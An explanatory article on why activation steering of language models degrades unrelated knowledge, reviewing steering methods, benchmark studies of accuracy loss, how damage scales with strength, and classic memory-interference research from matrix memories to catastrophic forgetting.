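# Why steering one internal representation damages a language model's unrelated knowledge

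## How steering works and how factual accuracy is measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An engineer finds a direction in those numbers that is associated with some trait, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user, and pushes them along that direction whenever the model runs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts steering among the lightweight methods of control because it needs no retraining. However, the steered model often gets worse at questions unrelated to the trait. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a single internal feature linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 68.8% to 36.0%,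 and its performance in mathematics fell along with the rest.

Steering a model towards refusal can also make it worse at mathematics, and the reason is not obvious. Any explanation has to start from how a model produces a fact.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list that the model computes for a token at a given layer is that token's activation. A layer does not replace the activation. It computes a correction and adds it, so that a running total, the residual stream, flows from the bottom of the stack to the top. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at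 layer ℓ as

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a is the output of the layer's attention part and m the output of its feed-forward part. After the last layer the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Since each layer only adds, anything that an engineer slips into the stream halfway up becomes part of what the later layers read.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mix of their contents. The feed-forward layers process each token separately. They multiply its activation by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function and multiply the result by a second matrix. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed interpreting these layers as a memory. In this interpretation, the first matrix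 holds keys, which are patterns that an activation may match, and the second holds values, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to each match. The layers would then map a subject to its attributes, for example from a pianist's name to music and composition.

Geva and colleagues traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts, using about 1,200 factual prompts per model that the model already completed correctly. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", early feed-forward layers add attributes of Beats Music to the activation at the subject's last token. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then travels to the end of the prompt, where attention heads in the upper layers use it to extract the right attribute, Apple, from the subject's activation. When the researchers blocked attention from the prompt's last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers,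 the probability of the correct answer dropped by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. They observed the extraction step in about 70% of predictions, so it is the usual route but probably not the only one.

A correct answer depends on the model's activations as well as its weights. Each time it answers, the model computes a series of matches and transfers from its activations, and steering can disrupt these without changing any weights.

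### Building and adding a steering vector

The basic operation is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, sets the size of the push.

Researchers usually compute v by comparing prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour and made two copies of each, one ending in the answer letter that displays the behaviour and one ending in the letter for its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter in both copies, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences across all the questions. To steer the model's later answers, they added this average to the activation at every token after the user's prompt.

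As a toy example, suppose each activation has three numbers and we compute the steering vector v from two pairs of prompts. The first pair gives (3, 1, 2) for refusing and (1, 1, 0) for complying, a difference of (2, 0, 2). The second gives (4, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 1), a difference of (4, 0, 0). The average difference is v = (3, 0, 1). If an unrelated question produces the activation h = (1, 2, 2), steering with α = 2 changes it to h + αv = (7, 2, 4).

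The 1 in the third place of v came from only one pair and may have nothing to do with refusal. Averaging over hundreds of pairs, as Panickssery and colleagues did, removes chance differences like this, but it cannot remove a difference that runs through the whole set. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes shuffling which letter marks the desired behaviour, because otherwise the vector may encode "A" rather than the behaviour.

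Steering also changes the activation's length, from 3 to 8.3. The middle number is still 2, but its share of the length has fallen from 0.67 to 0.24. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all rescale activations to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward part. The next layer therefore receives something closer to the middle number's share of the length than to the number itself. Vu and Nguyen also note that activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the same α is a much stronger push at some depths than at others.

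### Removing, rotating and clamping

Engineers also steer in ways other than plain addition. To remove a direction, they subtract from h whatever component it already has along v:

h′ = h − (h·s)s

Here s is v rescaled to length one, and h·s measures how far h extends along v. The toy activation (1, 2, 2) becomes (−0.5, 2, 1.5), which has no component along v. This method has no adjustable strength, so it can't remove the property only partly.

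Rotation turns the activation towards v and keeps its length constant. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write one version as

h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²)u)

where r is the original length, u is the direction of the part of h at right angles to s, and γ is the alignment with s that the engineer wants, from −1 to 1. The toy activation starts with an alignment of 0.53. Rotating it to 0.8 gives roughly (1.92, 1.41, 1.82), still of length 3, but the middle number has shrunk from 2 to 1.41 even though v has a zero there. With the length fixed, more of one direction means less of the others. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that this crowding does real harm. Across seven models, strong rotation at constant length could badly damage the prediction of ordinary text, and letting the activation grow by a modest amount, up to 20% in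 their tests, often repaired part of the damage without much change to the steering effect.

Clamping relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The largest one that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million directions, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token. Each direction ideally stands for one feature, a recognisable property of the text. An engineer can add a feature's direction to the stream like any other vector. In clamping, as *AxBench* (2025) describes it, the engineer instead fixes the feature's activity at a chosen value, rebuilds the activation, and puts back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. If the feature's activity was f and the target is c, the net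 effect is

h′ = h + (c − f)d

with d the feature's direction. So clamping is addition with a push that varies from token to token: large where the feature was silent, and zero where it already stood at the target. O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini in this way, and on most exam questions a refusal feature would presumably have been silent.

### What the tests measure

MMLU covers 57 subjects across science, technology, the humanities and the social sciences. It tests problem-solving as well as memory, so a lower score doesn't reflect only a loss of facts. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would average 25%. Phi-3 Mini's margin over guessing fell from about 44 points to 11, which is proportionally a larger drop than the fall in its raw score.

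Researchers also score the exam in different ways. Panickssery and colleagues cut each question to two options and reported the average probability of the correct one, which raises the expected score from guessing to 50%. Aparin and Gaintseva ranked the options by the probability the model gave them, on a fixed subset of 300 questions. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) sampled ten written answers per question to compute accuracy. Ranking always yields an answer, so a steered model that would have declined to answer in writing can still be marked correct, whereas a written refusal normally counts as an error.

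Direct factual questions give the model no answers to choose from. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with questions such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). Each fact also has a multiple-choice version. Most of the 13 models they tested were worse at producing an answer when the question reversed the order in which the source text presented the fact, but the reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. Recognising a listed answer is evidently easier than recalling it, so a steered model could keep most of its MMLU score and still do worse on direct questions.

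They calculate accuracy as the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct plus incorrect ones, which leaves out unattempted answers. Unattempted and partly correct answers together made up less than 5% of the answers in their data. But unattempted answers might be common in a model steered towards caution, and this formula would then hide the change.

### Three things a lower score can mean

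When a steered model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, it may no longer store the fact, or it may store the fact but fail to retrieve it. It may also retrieve the fact but not state it, because it hedges, declines to answer, or answers in a format the grader cannot parse.

Calderon and colleagues distinguished facts a model lacks from facts it stores but fails to retrieve, without examining its internals. They gave the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and counted the fact as stored if the model could complete the passage, or answer a question placed at the end of it, more than half the time. They counted the fact as known only if the model also passed four plain questions that varied in wording and direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably recall between a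 quarter and a third of them. Ordinary models therefore already fail to retrieve many facts they store, and steering could increase these failures without destroying any stored facts.

It is harder to detect when the model knows an answer but does not state it. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in their benchmark results and found none, so refusals do not explain the collapse in Phi-3 Mini's score. They also found that the steered model picked option C far more often than any other. The model may have defaulted to C because it had retrieved no answer, or a bias towards C may have overridden an answer it had retrieved. The exam score alone is not enough to show which happened.

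One of the three meanings, that the facts are gone, does not apply to steering done only while the model runs, because the weights never change. If the engineer removes the vector and asks the same question in a fresh conversation, the model repeats its original computation and gives its original answers. The conversation has to be fresh because text written under steering would still influence what follows. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a vector is mathematically the same as temporarily changing a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output. *MidSteer* (2026) notes that engineers can also build the removal of a direction into the weight matrices to save computation, in which case the weights do change. Model editing also rewrites weights, so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen fact, and a lower score on other facts may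 then mean that those facts are gone.

### Candidate causes

For steering, that leaves failed retrieval and unstated answers, and researchers have suggested or implied five ways in which a push might produce them.

- Models appear to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions overlap and a push along one also disturbs others.
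- The steering vector may mix in other properties that happened to separate the two sets of prompts; Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, found components related to rejecting requests inside a vector meant to capture unsafe content.
- A large push may create off-distribution activations, unlike those the later layers received in training, and Xu and colleagues attribute most of the loss of coherent, on-task output to this.
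- Attention heads compute their weights from activations, so a push may redirect attention away from the tokens that carry the needed fact.
- The push may change the model's willingness to answer, most plausibly when the target is refusal or caution.

Several of these causes can operate at once. Damage from overlap or a mixed vector should depend heavily on which direction the engineer chooses, while off-distribution activations should become a problem for almost any direction once the steering is strong enough.

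## How much accuracy steered models lose

Steering can make a model lose more than half of its correct answers about facts it has recently learned. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program found this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, while testing whether steering could reduce hallucination (stating invented facts as if they were true).

### Newly learned facts

The researchers suspected that teaching a model new facts also makes it more likely to invent them. True but unfamiliar facts and invented ones are equally new to the model, so training it to state the first kind might encourage it to state the second. To test this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, too recent for Qwen to have learned, and rephrase each into 20 question-and-answer conversations. They then fine-tuned Qwen (trained it further) on this small set of conversations.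 Accuracy on newly worded questions about the facts rose from about 6% to 93%. It did not start at zero because some of the events could be guessed from earlier ones. The researchers also had a judge model rate hallucination in 200 answers to 20 other questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning raised this score above its original level of about 20.

The researchers tried two ways of bringing hallucination back down, both at every layer. Steering the fine-tuned model while it ran worked at a strength of 2.0, but accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% to 37%, and MMLU accuracy also dropped substantially. Preventative steering, which the researchers applied only during fine-tuning, reduced hallucination to the same level at a strength of 1.25. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% and MMLU accuracy barely changed, possibly because the model could learn the facts without also learning to make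 things up.

Part of the 56-point fall under run-time steering may be the intended effect. A vector against hallucination should make a model more likely to answer "I don't know", and if the model represents new facts and inventions similarly, steering against inventions will also suppress new facts. The grader checked only whether each answer matched the fact, so "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong name. This explanation is an inference, since the researchers did not report how many failures were refusals and how many were errors.

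Caution probably doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. MMLU covers things the model could already answer before fine-tuning and is multiple choice, so a reluctance to guess should matter less there. The researchers also describe run-time steering as prone to breaking the model. The 79% result shows that a model can return to its original hallucination score and still answer most of the questions. However, the run-time vector may have made the model far more cautious than it needed to be, so the remaining 42-point gap may not all be damage. Counting the "don't know" answers separately or testing the same 1,000 facts in multiple-choice form would help settle this.

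*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering models to judge arguments by their logical form, whether or not the conclusions are believable. Under this steering, accuracy fell sharply on factual-knowledge tasks but often fell less on formal logic. The steering vector suppresses the content of what the model reads, so a loss of factual accuracy is close to the intended effect.

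### Exam scores under feature steering

Targets such as humour or political neutrality allow a cleaner test, because they shouldn't require a model to get chemistry wrong. In an early systematic test of this kind in 2024, Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features, mostly related to social bias and political views, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range.

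All 29 features shared this safe range, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that the damage depended more on the strength of the steering than on its direction. But the 29 features, out of millions available, came from a narrow set of topics. The scores also fluctuated even when the steering strength was near zero, so the test could have missed a small loss inside the safe range. The researchers steered the whole prompt, including the exam question, which may have affected how the model processed the question.

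Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, report a similar safe range on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. They also amplified a feature for awareness of gender bias and asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". At a strength of 5, the model completed the sentence and added a remark about pronouns in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

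Steering can change other behaviours even when exam scores stay flat. Within the safe range, steering the same gender feature raised a measure of age bias by 13%. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) documents such spillovers among 67 behaviours in three models.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger loss at the default setting of Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a description such as "be humorous", generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds sparse-autoencoder features that separate the two sets, and chooses a value for each feature. The researchers tested 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and asked two Llama models to reason in writing before answering. They compared Auto Steer with a plain request for the behaviour in the prompt, with both together,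 and with neither. A judge model rated coherence and the strength of the behaviour, each out of 5.

| Method | Accuracy, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Behaviour, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Behaviour, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 85.5% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Prompt only | 66.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 | 86.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Auto Steer only | 46.3% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 73.4% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
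| Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 79.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. On the 8B model, steering towards an educational style cut accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of random guessing, and steering towards humour cut it to 32.2%. Steering towards concise or diplomatic answers left it at 60.8%. With only 171 questions per behaviour, chance can move a score by about 7 points either way, so steering towards those two styles may not have reduced accuracy at all.

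Sprejer and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls because of the steering rather than the behaviour it produces, since a prompt asking for the same behaviour did not lower accuracy. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the prompt barely changed the 70B model's behaviour and so had little chance to affect its accuracy. The 8B model provides better evidence, because adding the prompt to Auto Steer strengthened the behaviour from 3.3 to 3.9 and raised accuracy from 46.3% to 52.9%. If the behaviour were doing the damage, accuracy should have fallen further.

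Some of the lost points may reflect answers that the model had worked out but failed to state. The researchers marked a response wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and such responses were usually incoherent. Across all responses, coherence and accuracy correlated at about 0.3. The least coherent responses were right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent 70% to 90%. This pattern could arise whether the model lost the answer or had it but rambled without stating it.

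In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared steering with prompting across a range of strengths. They tested 19 activation-steering methods, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, with up to 500 target concepts and 11 measures of side effects. No steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than the better prompting method did without causing more side effects overall. On the 9B model, one of the strongest methods, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.3 on a 2-point scale, but the 11 measures worsened by an average of 12% of their ranges. Prompting kept its advantage when the measures were no longer weighted equally, in more than 99% of a million random reweightings and in about 90% of those that let a few measures dominate.

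Yang and colleagues took MMLU answers from the probabilities the model gave each option, so rambling or badly formatted answers can't explain any MMLU loss they observed. But they trained the methods on examples that include the concept even where it makes little sense, so a method that learned its task well would lose points on one of the 11 measures, which is whether the response stays relevant to the user's request.

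Overall scores can also hide which answers changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed the stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated ones. The models people talk to, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are fine-tuned, so the finding matters for most practical uses. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions and so entangles unrelated behaviours.

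### Studies that found little or no loss

Other researchers have steered models with almost no loss of general ability. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, applied five steering methods to fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In another, they steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the model had learned. In both, the models largely kept their fluency and their accuracy on MMLU and school-level mathematics.

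In the second case the models also kept answering accurately from memory when there was no text to follow, whereas Qwen's accuracy fell to 37%. Both vectors targeted something called hallucination, but Goyal and Daumé's concerned which of two sources to trust. The one used on Qwen discouraged unsupported claims in general, and it was tested on facts the model had only just learned. The side effects evidently differ with the kind of hallucination targeted.

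*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering models on moral values such as fairness or loyalty preserved MMLU accuracy at all the strengths tested. The test used 2,000 questions, enough to detect a drop of more than two or three points. Vu and Nguyen rotated activations through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees and found that scores on a suite of short benchmarks mostly held and often exceeded the unsteered model's. But in one region of the circle, accuracy dropped on every benchmark. They attribute this to a competing feature in the same plane and think smaller models are more prone to the problem. Some of the lost marks in mathematics were due to formatting, as the model had often produced the correct answer.

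These experiments differ in many ways at once, so a direct comparison cannot isolate what protects a model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers a better one, with three methods and two targets on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each method ran at its chosen working strength:

| Method | MMLU change, honesty | MMLU change, compassion |
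|---|---|---|
| StMP | about −3 points | almost none |
| StTP | about −16 points | about −4 points |
| SwFC | about −13 points | about −7 points |

StTP barely reduced accuracy when steering for compassion but reduced it much more when steering for honesty. The paper attributes this to neutral tokens, whose activations fall on the wrong side of the boundary StTP uses to recognise honesty, so the method changes them strongly even though they need no correction. The accuracy loss therefore depended less on the vector's meaning than on how far it moved the activations of an ordinary exam question. StMP lost only about 3 points when steering for honesty.

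The effect of steering more layers also varies. Each push stays in the residual stream, so a vector added at every layer accumulates on the way up, which may be one reason run-time steering damaged Qwen's performance so much. But when Yang and colleagues compared A-PSR, which steers every layer, with a single-layer version, A-PSR did better. On the 9B model, it expressed concepts more strongly (a gain of 1.41 against 1.22) and lost less relevance (0.20 against 0.33), all on 2-point scales. A-PSR learns how hard to push each token, and many small, well-placed pushes may disturb a model less than one large one.

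Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when steered, but the evidence is weak. Compared with no steering, Auto Steer lowered Llama 8B's accuracy by about 18 points and the 70B model's by about 12. But Sprejer and colleagues used one default setting throughout, and they acknowledge that the setting could explain the difference. Yang and colleagues mostly steered both Gemma models at layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way up the smaller model but halfway up the larger one, so their results do not isolate the effect of size.

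### How the loss grows with strength

Steering strengths from different studies are not comparable, because each multiplies a vector of a different length in a different model. Anthropic's safe limit was 5, Qwen's accuracy fell to 37% at 2.0, and StTP used 36 for honesty. The shape of the accuracy curve is easier to compare. Accuracy typically stays flat or rises slightly under weak steering, then falls steeply and levels off near or below guessing. Fluency can follow a similar pattern. In the experiments on logical form, it largely held at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 and deteriorated significantly from 0.8.

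Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived much of this shape mathematically. They analysed a simplified model with one activation per context and one linear map from activations to token scores, and assumed that it had learned the word frequencies in its training data perfectly. Steering with strength α then changes the score of each token z from s(z) to

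s(z) + α·m(z)

where m(z) measures how much more probable z is in the prompts that show the target concept than in the prompts that do not. The model's loss is a standard measure of how badly its probabilities fit the true text. As α changes, the slope of the loss for a given context is

(average of m under the steered model's probabilities) − (average of m under the true frequencies)

Without steering the two averages are equal, because the model has learned the true frequencies, so the slope is zero. The first effect to appear is therefore quadratic:

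increase in loss ≈ ½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of m among the tokens that might come next, averaged over contexts. Suppose that in some context "Paris" follows 90% of the time and "Lyon" 10%, and that m is +1 for Paris and −1 for Lyon. Then V is 0.36. A strength of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.0018, and doubling the strength quadruples the damage to about 0.0072.

The intended effect, a higher probability of the target concept, instead follows an S-shaped curve that rises from the start and then saturates. Weak steering therefore changes behaviour noticeably with little damage, while steering past saturation mostly adds damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, ranging from a tiny one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters, and measured the loss on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the loss rose as the steering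 strength moved away from zero in either direction, and eventually levelled off. The concept's S-curve was less regular, especially when they steered early layers.

Their formula implies that steering always does some harm, yet Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raises MMLU scores. The two results are compatible because the slope is zero only for text that resembles the training data, and an exam is a different kind of text. If an exam accepts only Paris in the example above, the true average of m becomes 1 while the model's is still 0.8, so the slope is −0.2. A small push towards Paris then helps, and a small push the other way hurts. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues reversed vectors that had raised MMLU scores, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. Weak steering therefore doesn't help in general, and some of the small improvements in the literature may come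 from a chance match between vector and exam.

The example also suggests why accuracy can stay flat while the loss is already rising. Paris's score leads Lyon's by about 2.2, and each unit of steering towards Lyon closes the gap by 2, so the answer flips only at a strength of about 1.1. Below that, the probability of Paris falls but the model still answers correctly. An exam score should therefore hold at first and then fall as stronger steering flips more answers, starting with those where the correct answer had the smallest lead. None of these experiments sorted exam questions by the model's original confidence, which would be a simple way to check this.

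Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α grows, a standard language model's next-token scores approach values that depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. The model rescales activations before using them, so a large enough vector outweighs everything else. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words under steering towards joy included "happiness" and "laughter", regardless of the preceding text. A model in this state would give the same letter for every exam question and score about 25%. The steered Phi-3 Mini, which was strongly biased towards option C, may have been partway to this state, though its 36% score shows that the questions still had some influence. Scores can fall below 25% if the model stops giving a readable option. SwFC fell below that level in one condition at high strength.

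### What the scores cannot explain

Benchmarks are good at measuring how much accuracy falls at a given steering strength. With the right scoring, they can also rule out some explanations for the drop, as Yang and colleagues did for badly formatted answers. They are less reliable for showing that a model is undamaged, because a multiple-choice exam can miss a collapse in open-ended writing.

Accuracy curves provide little evidence about why accuracy fell. The quadratic rise in loss comes from a simplified model with no later layers, so it doesn't depend on off-distribution activations disrupting them. It requires only a vector that changes token probabilities in contexts where the model was already right. In a real network, the same gentle rise could come from overlapping features, a mixed steering vector, or later layers that gradually stop working. The flat end of the curve is equally uninformative,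 because steering far enough in almost any direction produces it.

Accuracy loss differed between directions. StTP reduced accuracy four times as much for honesty as for compassion, and Auto Steer nearly halved the 8B model's accuracy for humour while barely changing it for concise answers. But neither experiment kept the size of the push the same across directions, so the more damaging directions may have moved the activations further. To separate the effect of direction from the effect of size, researchers need to keep the size of the push fixed while they change its direction, or examine what happens inside the model as an answer goes wrong.

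## What classic memory theory says about interference

Memories that share storage can disturb one another. In retroactive interference, new learning makes older material harder to recall, while in proactive interference, older material makes new material harder to remember. In a classic 1959 experiment on retroactive interference, Barnes and Underwood taught people to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then taught them a different adjective for each syllable. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, people lost the first list only gradually.

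Early computer models of memory showed interference too, sometimes far more severe, and their mathematics is simple enough to work through by hand. The mathematics also shows how a memory can give wrong answers even though everything stored in it is intact, as happens when a language model is steered while it runs.

### Crosstalk in a matrix memory

Two papers from 1972 describe almost the same memory. Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* presents it as a way to store and look up patterns, while Anderson's *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* models one group of neurons sending signals to another.

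The memory holds pairs, each made of a key k and a value v, both lists of numbers. To store a pair, we multiply every number in v by every number in k, which gives a grid of products written vkᵀ, and add this grid to the ones already there:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

In Anderson's model, each entry of the matrix W is the strength of a connection between two neurons, and it changes in proportion to the product of their activities. All the stored pairs of patterns are added together in this matrix, so no pair has a separate location.

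To recall a value, we multiply W by its key. If every key has length one, the first key returns

Wk₁ = v₁ + v₂(k₂·k₁) + v₃(k₃·k₁) + …

The dot product k₂·k₁ measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term is the value we want, and the remaining terms are crosstalk from other stored values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the one in use. Kohonen pointed out that recall is perfect when all the keys are at right angles.

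Suppose the memory stores two capitals. The question about France has the key (1, 0) and the question about Italy has the key (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. The values are (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome, so the two numbers in the output are the scores for Paris and Rome. Adding the two grids gives a W with the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The France key now returns 1 for Paris and 0.6 for Rome, so storing Italy's capital has reduced Paris's lead from 1 to 0.4.

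Small overlaps can also add up. If we store a third question whose answer is Rome, with the key (0.6, −0.8), its key also overlaps with the France key by 0.6. The France key then returns 1 for Paris and 1.2 for Rome, so the memory gives the wrong capital even though neither of the other keys is especially close to the France key.

Anderson calculated how this background noise grows with the number of stored pairs. The model had N neurons in each group and M connections to each neuron, and the task was to recognise a pattern among K other stored associations. When the patterns were unrelated, the ratio of signal power to noise power was MN/K. Doubling the number of stored associations therefore halves the ratio, and a larger or more densely connected memory can hold more associations at the same ratio.

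However, keys can overlap without causing crosstalk. Kohonen (1973) described a choice of W that recalls every value perfectly, provided that there are no more pairs than numbers in a key and no key is a weighted sum of the others. For the two capitals, this W has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The France key returns exactly (1, 0) and the Italy key exactly (0, 1), even though the keys overlap by 0.6, because the negative entry cancels the leak. A network that learns by repeatedly reducing its errors can find such cancellations, so overlapping representations in a trained model need not cause errors in ordinary use.

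### Why a Hopfield network fails suddenly

Kohonen also considered a memory in which each pattern serves as its own key, so part of a pattern can retrieve the rest. In a simulation, two patterns on a grid of 140 points shared 4,000 randomly chosen connections, and a fragment of either pattern retrieved most of that pattern.

John Hopfield's 1982 network applies this idea repeatedly. Each of its N units is either +1 or −1. A unit adds up the values of the others, weighted by W, and takes the sign of the total as its new value. The units keep updating until nothing changes, and the pattern they settle into is the recalled memory.

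If the network stores P random patterns and starts exactly on one of them, each of its N units receives its correct value, of size 1, plus crosstalk with a typical size of √(P/N). A unit flips to the wrong sign only if the crosstalk opposes the correct value and is larger than 1. At the first update, about 0.08% of the units flip when P is a tenth of N and about 1.3% when P is a fifth of N, an increase that doesn't suggest a sudden failure.

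Yet in 1985 Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated that recall fails suddenly when the number of random patterns passes about 0.138 times the number of units, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. Just below this limit the network settles into a state with roughly 1.6% of its units wrong, while just above it the network drifts to a state that bears little resemblance to the stored pattern.

Recall fails through feedback, because every wrong unit sends a wrong signal to all the others and adds to their crosstalk. Below the storage limit, the correct majority of units corrects most of the wrong ones. Above it, each error causes enough further errors that they keep spreading. All the stored patterns become unreliable together because they face about the same level of crosstalk.

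The limit of 0.138 is specific to this network and storage rule, so it doesn't give an estimate of how much a language model can hold. A plain matrix memory, which is read once, gets worse smoothly as noise increases, but a memory that works on its own output can collapse. A language model passes each layer's output to the next and reads its own earlier words as it writes, so small errors could grow in it too, although Hopfield's analysis doesn't show that they do.

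### New learning that erases old

McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 how badly a trained network could forget. Their network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. It learned by backpropagation, which adjusts the weights after an example to reduce the error. They first trained it on the 17 sums that involve a one, such as 1+5 and 8+1, until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that involve a two.

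Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that the network's accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after a second. French reports that it fell to 1% after about ten passes and to zero by the fifteenth.

The way the network represented digits helps to explain this. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units in a row of twelve, and consecutive digits shared two of those units. The inputs for 1+5 and 2+5 therefore shared five of their six active digit units, although their answers were 6 and 7. Most of the weights that changed to produce the new answer were also used to produce the old one.

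McCloskey and Cohen then gave a network a version of the two-list experiment. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares the human and network results. People still recalled more than half of the first list after they had stopped improving on the second. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got a single item on the second list right.

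*Connectionist Models of Recognition Memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same rapid forgetting in networks that learned items one after another. According to French, it appeared in networks of several types and sizes. Ratcliff also found that further learning did not reliably improve a network's ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. These models were based on encoders, which learn to reproduce their input. An encoder that becomes good at copying in general will also copy new items well, which may be why studied items became harder to distinguish from them.

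It was less clear how much of the old knowledge the network had lost. Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the addition network and saw a similar collapse on the ones, from 16 correct answers out of 16 to an average of 2.8 after five passes through the twos. They then retrained it on the ones together with the threes, which it had never seen. Its accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. Over the first 25 passes, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, while a control run in which both sets were new showed no difference. The weights therefore still held information about the ones that the accuracy score had not reflected. But French notes that later researchers found cases where catastrophic forgetting was not this shallow.

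### Separated codes and interleaved practice

If overlap causes the damage, a network should forget less when its internal representations overlap less. French tested this with activation sharpening, which slightly raises the activity of the most active hidden units for each pattern and lowers the activity of the rest. Each memory then depends on a few units, so two memories are less likely to share them. Sharpening greatly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns.

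Reducing the overlap between representations also made the networks worse at applying what they had learned to new examples. A network can predict that a sparrow flies because its representation of a sparrow resembles those of a robin and a canary. If the three representations do not overlap, learning about robins cannot damage the network's knowledge of sparrows, but it cannot add to that knowledge either. Overlap allows generalisation, so a useful network needs some of it.

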